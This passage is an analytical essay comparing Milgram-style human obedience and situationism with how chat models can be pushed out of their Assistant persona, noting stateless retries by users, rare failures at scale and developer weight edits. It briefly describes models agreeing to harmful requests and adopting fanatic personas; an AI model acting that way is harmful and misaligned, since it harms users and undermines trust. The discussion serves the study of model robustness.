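Milgram's experiments show how far ordinary people will go in following instructions, which resembles a model agreeing to a harmful request. But the volunteers didn't come to believe in cruelty, so the experiments don't show that people take on a new outlook as easily. Reading a paragraph that describes a revolutionary wouldn't turn most people into one. A normal adult's opinions are probably much harder to displace than a chat model's, although a person asked to play the revolutionary might also pick the radical answers on a questionnaire.

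The comparison with people also has limits, because thousands of conversations can use the same weights at once, and the model may be a fanatic in one and the Assistant in the rest. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole. On that view, each conversation could have its own degree of moderation. Rare failures also matter more when there are so many conversations. If a model loses its moderation in one conversation in 10,000, a product with a million conversations a day will have about 100 such cases every day.

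A volunteer who obeyed the scientist in Milgram's experiment would remember it and might be warier the next time, and his friends might think less of him. A model usually starts each conversation with no record of the last one, so someone who fails to displace its persona can try again as often as they like. Doris recommended that people who know their weaknesses avoid the situations that bring them out. A chat model generally can't do this, because users and developers choose what goes into its context.

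Developers can edit a model's weights, which has no real human counterpart. People usually take years to change their politics, and they can notice the change and resist it. A developer can change a model's outlook in an afternoon with a few thousand examples, and can restore the original weights exactly from a saved copy.
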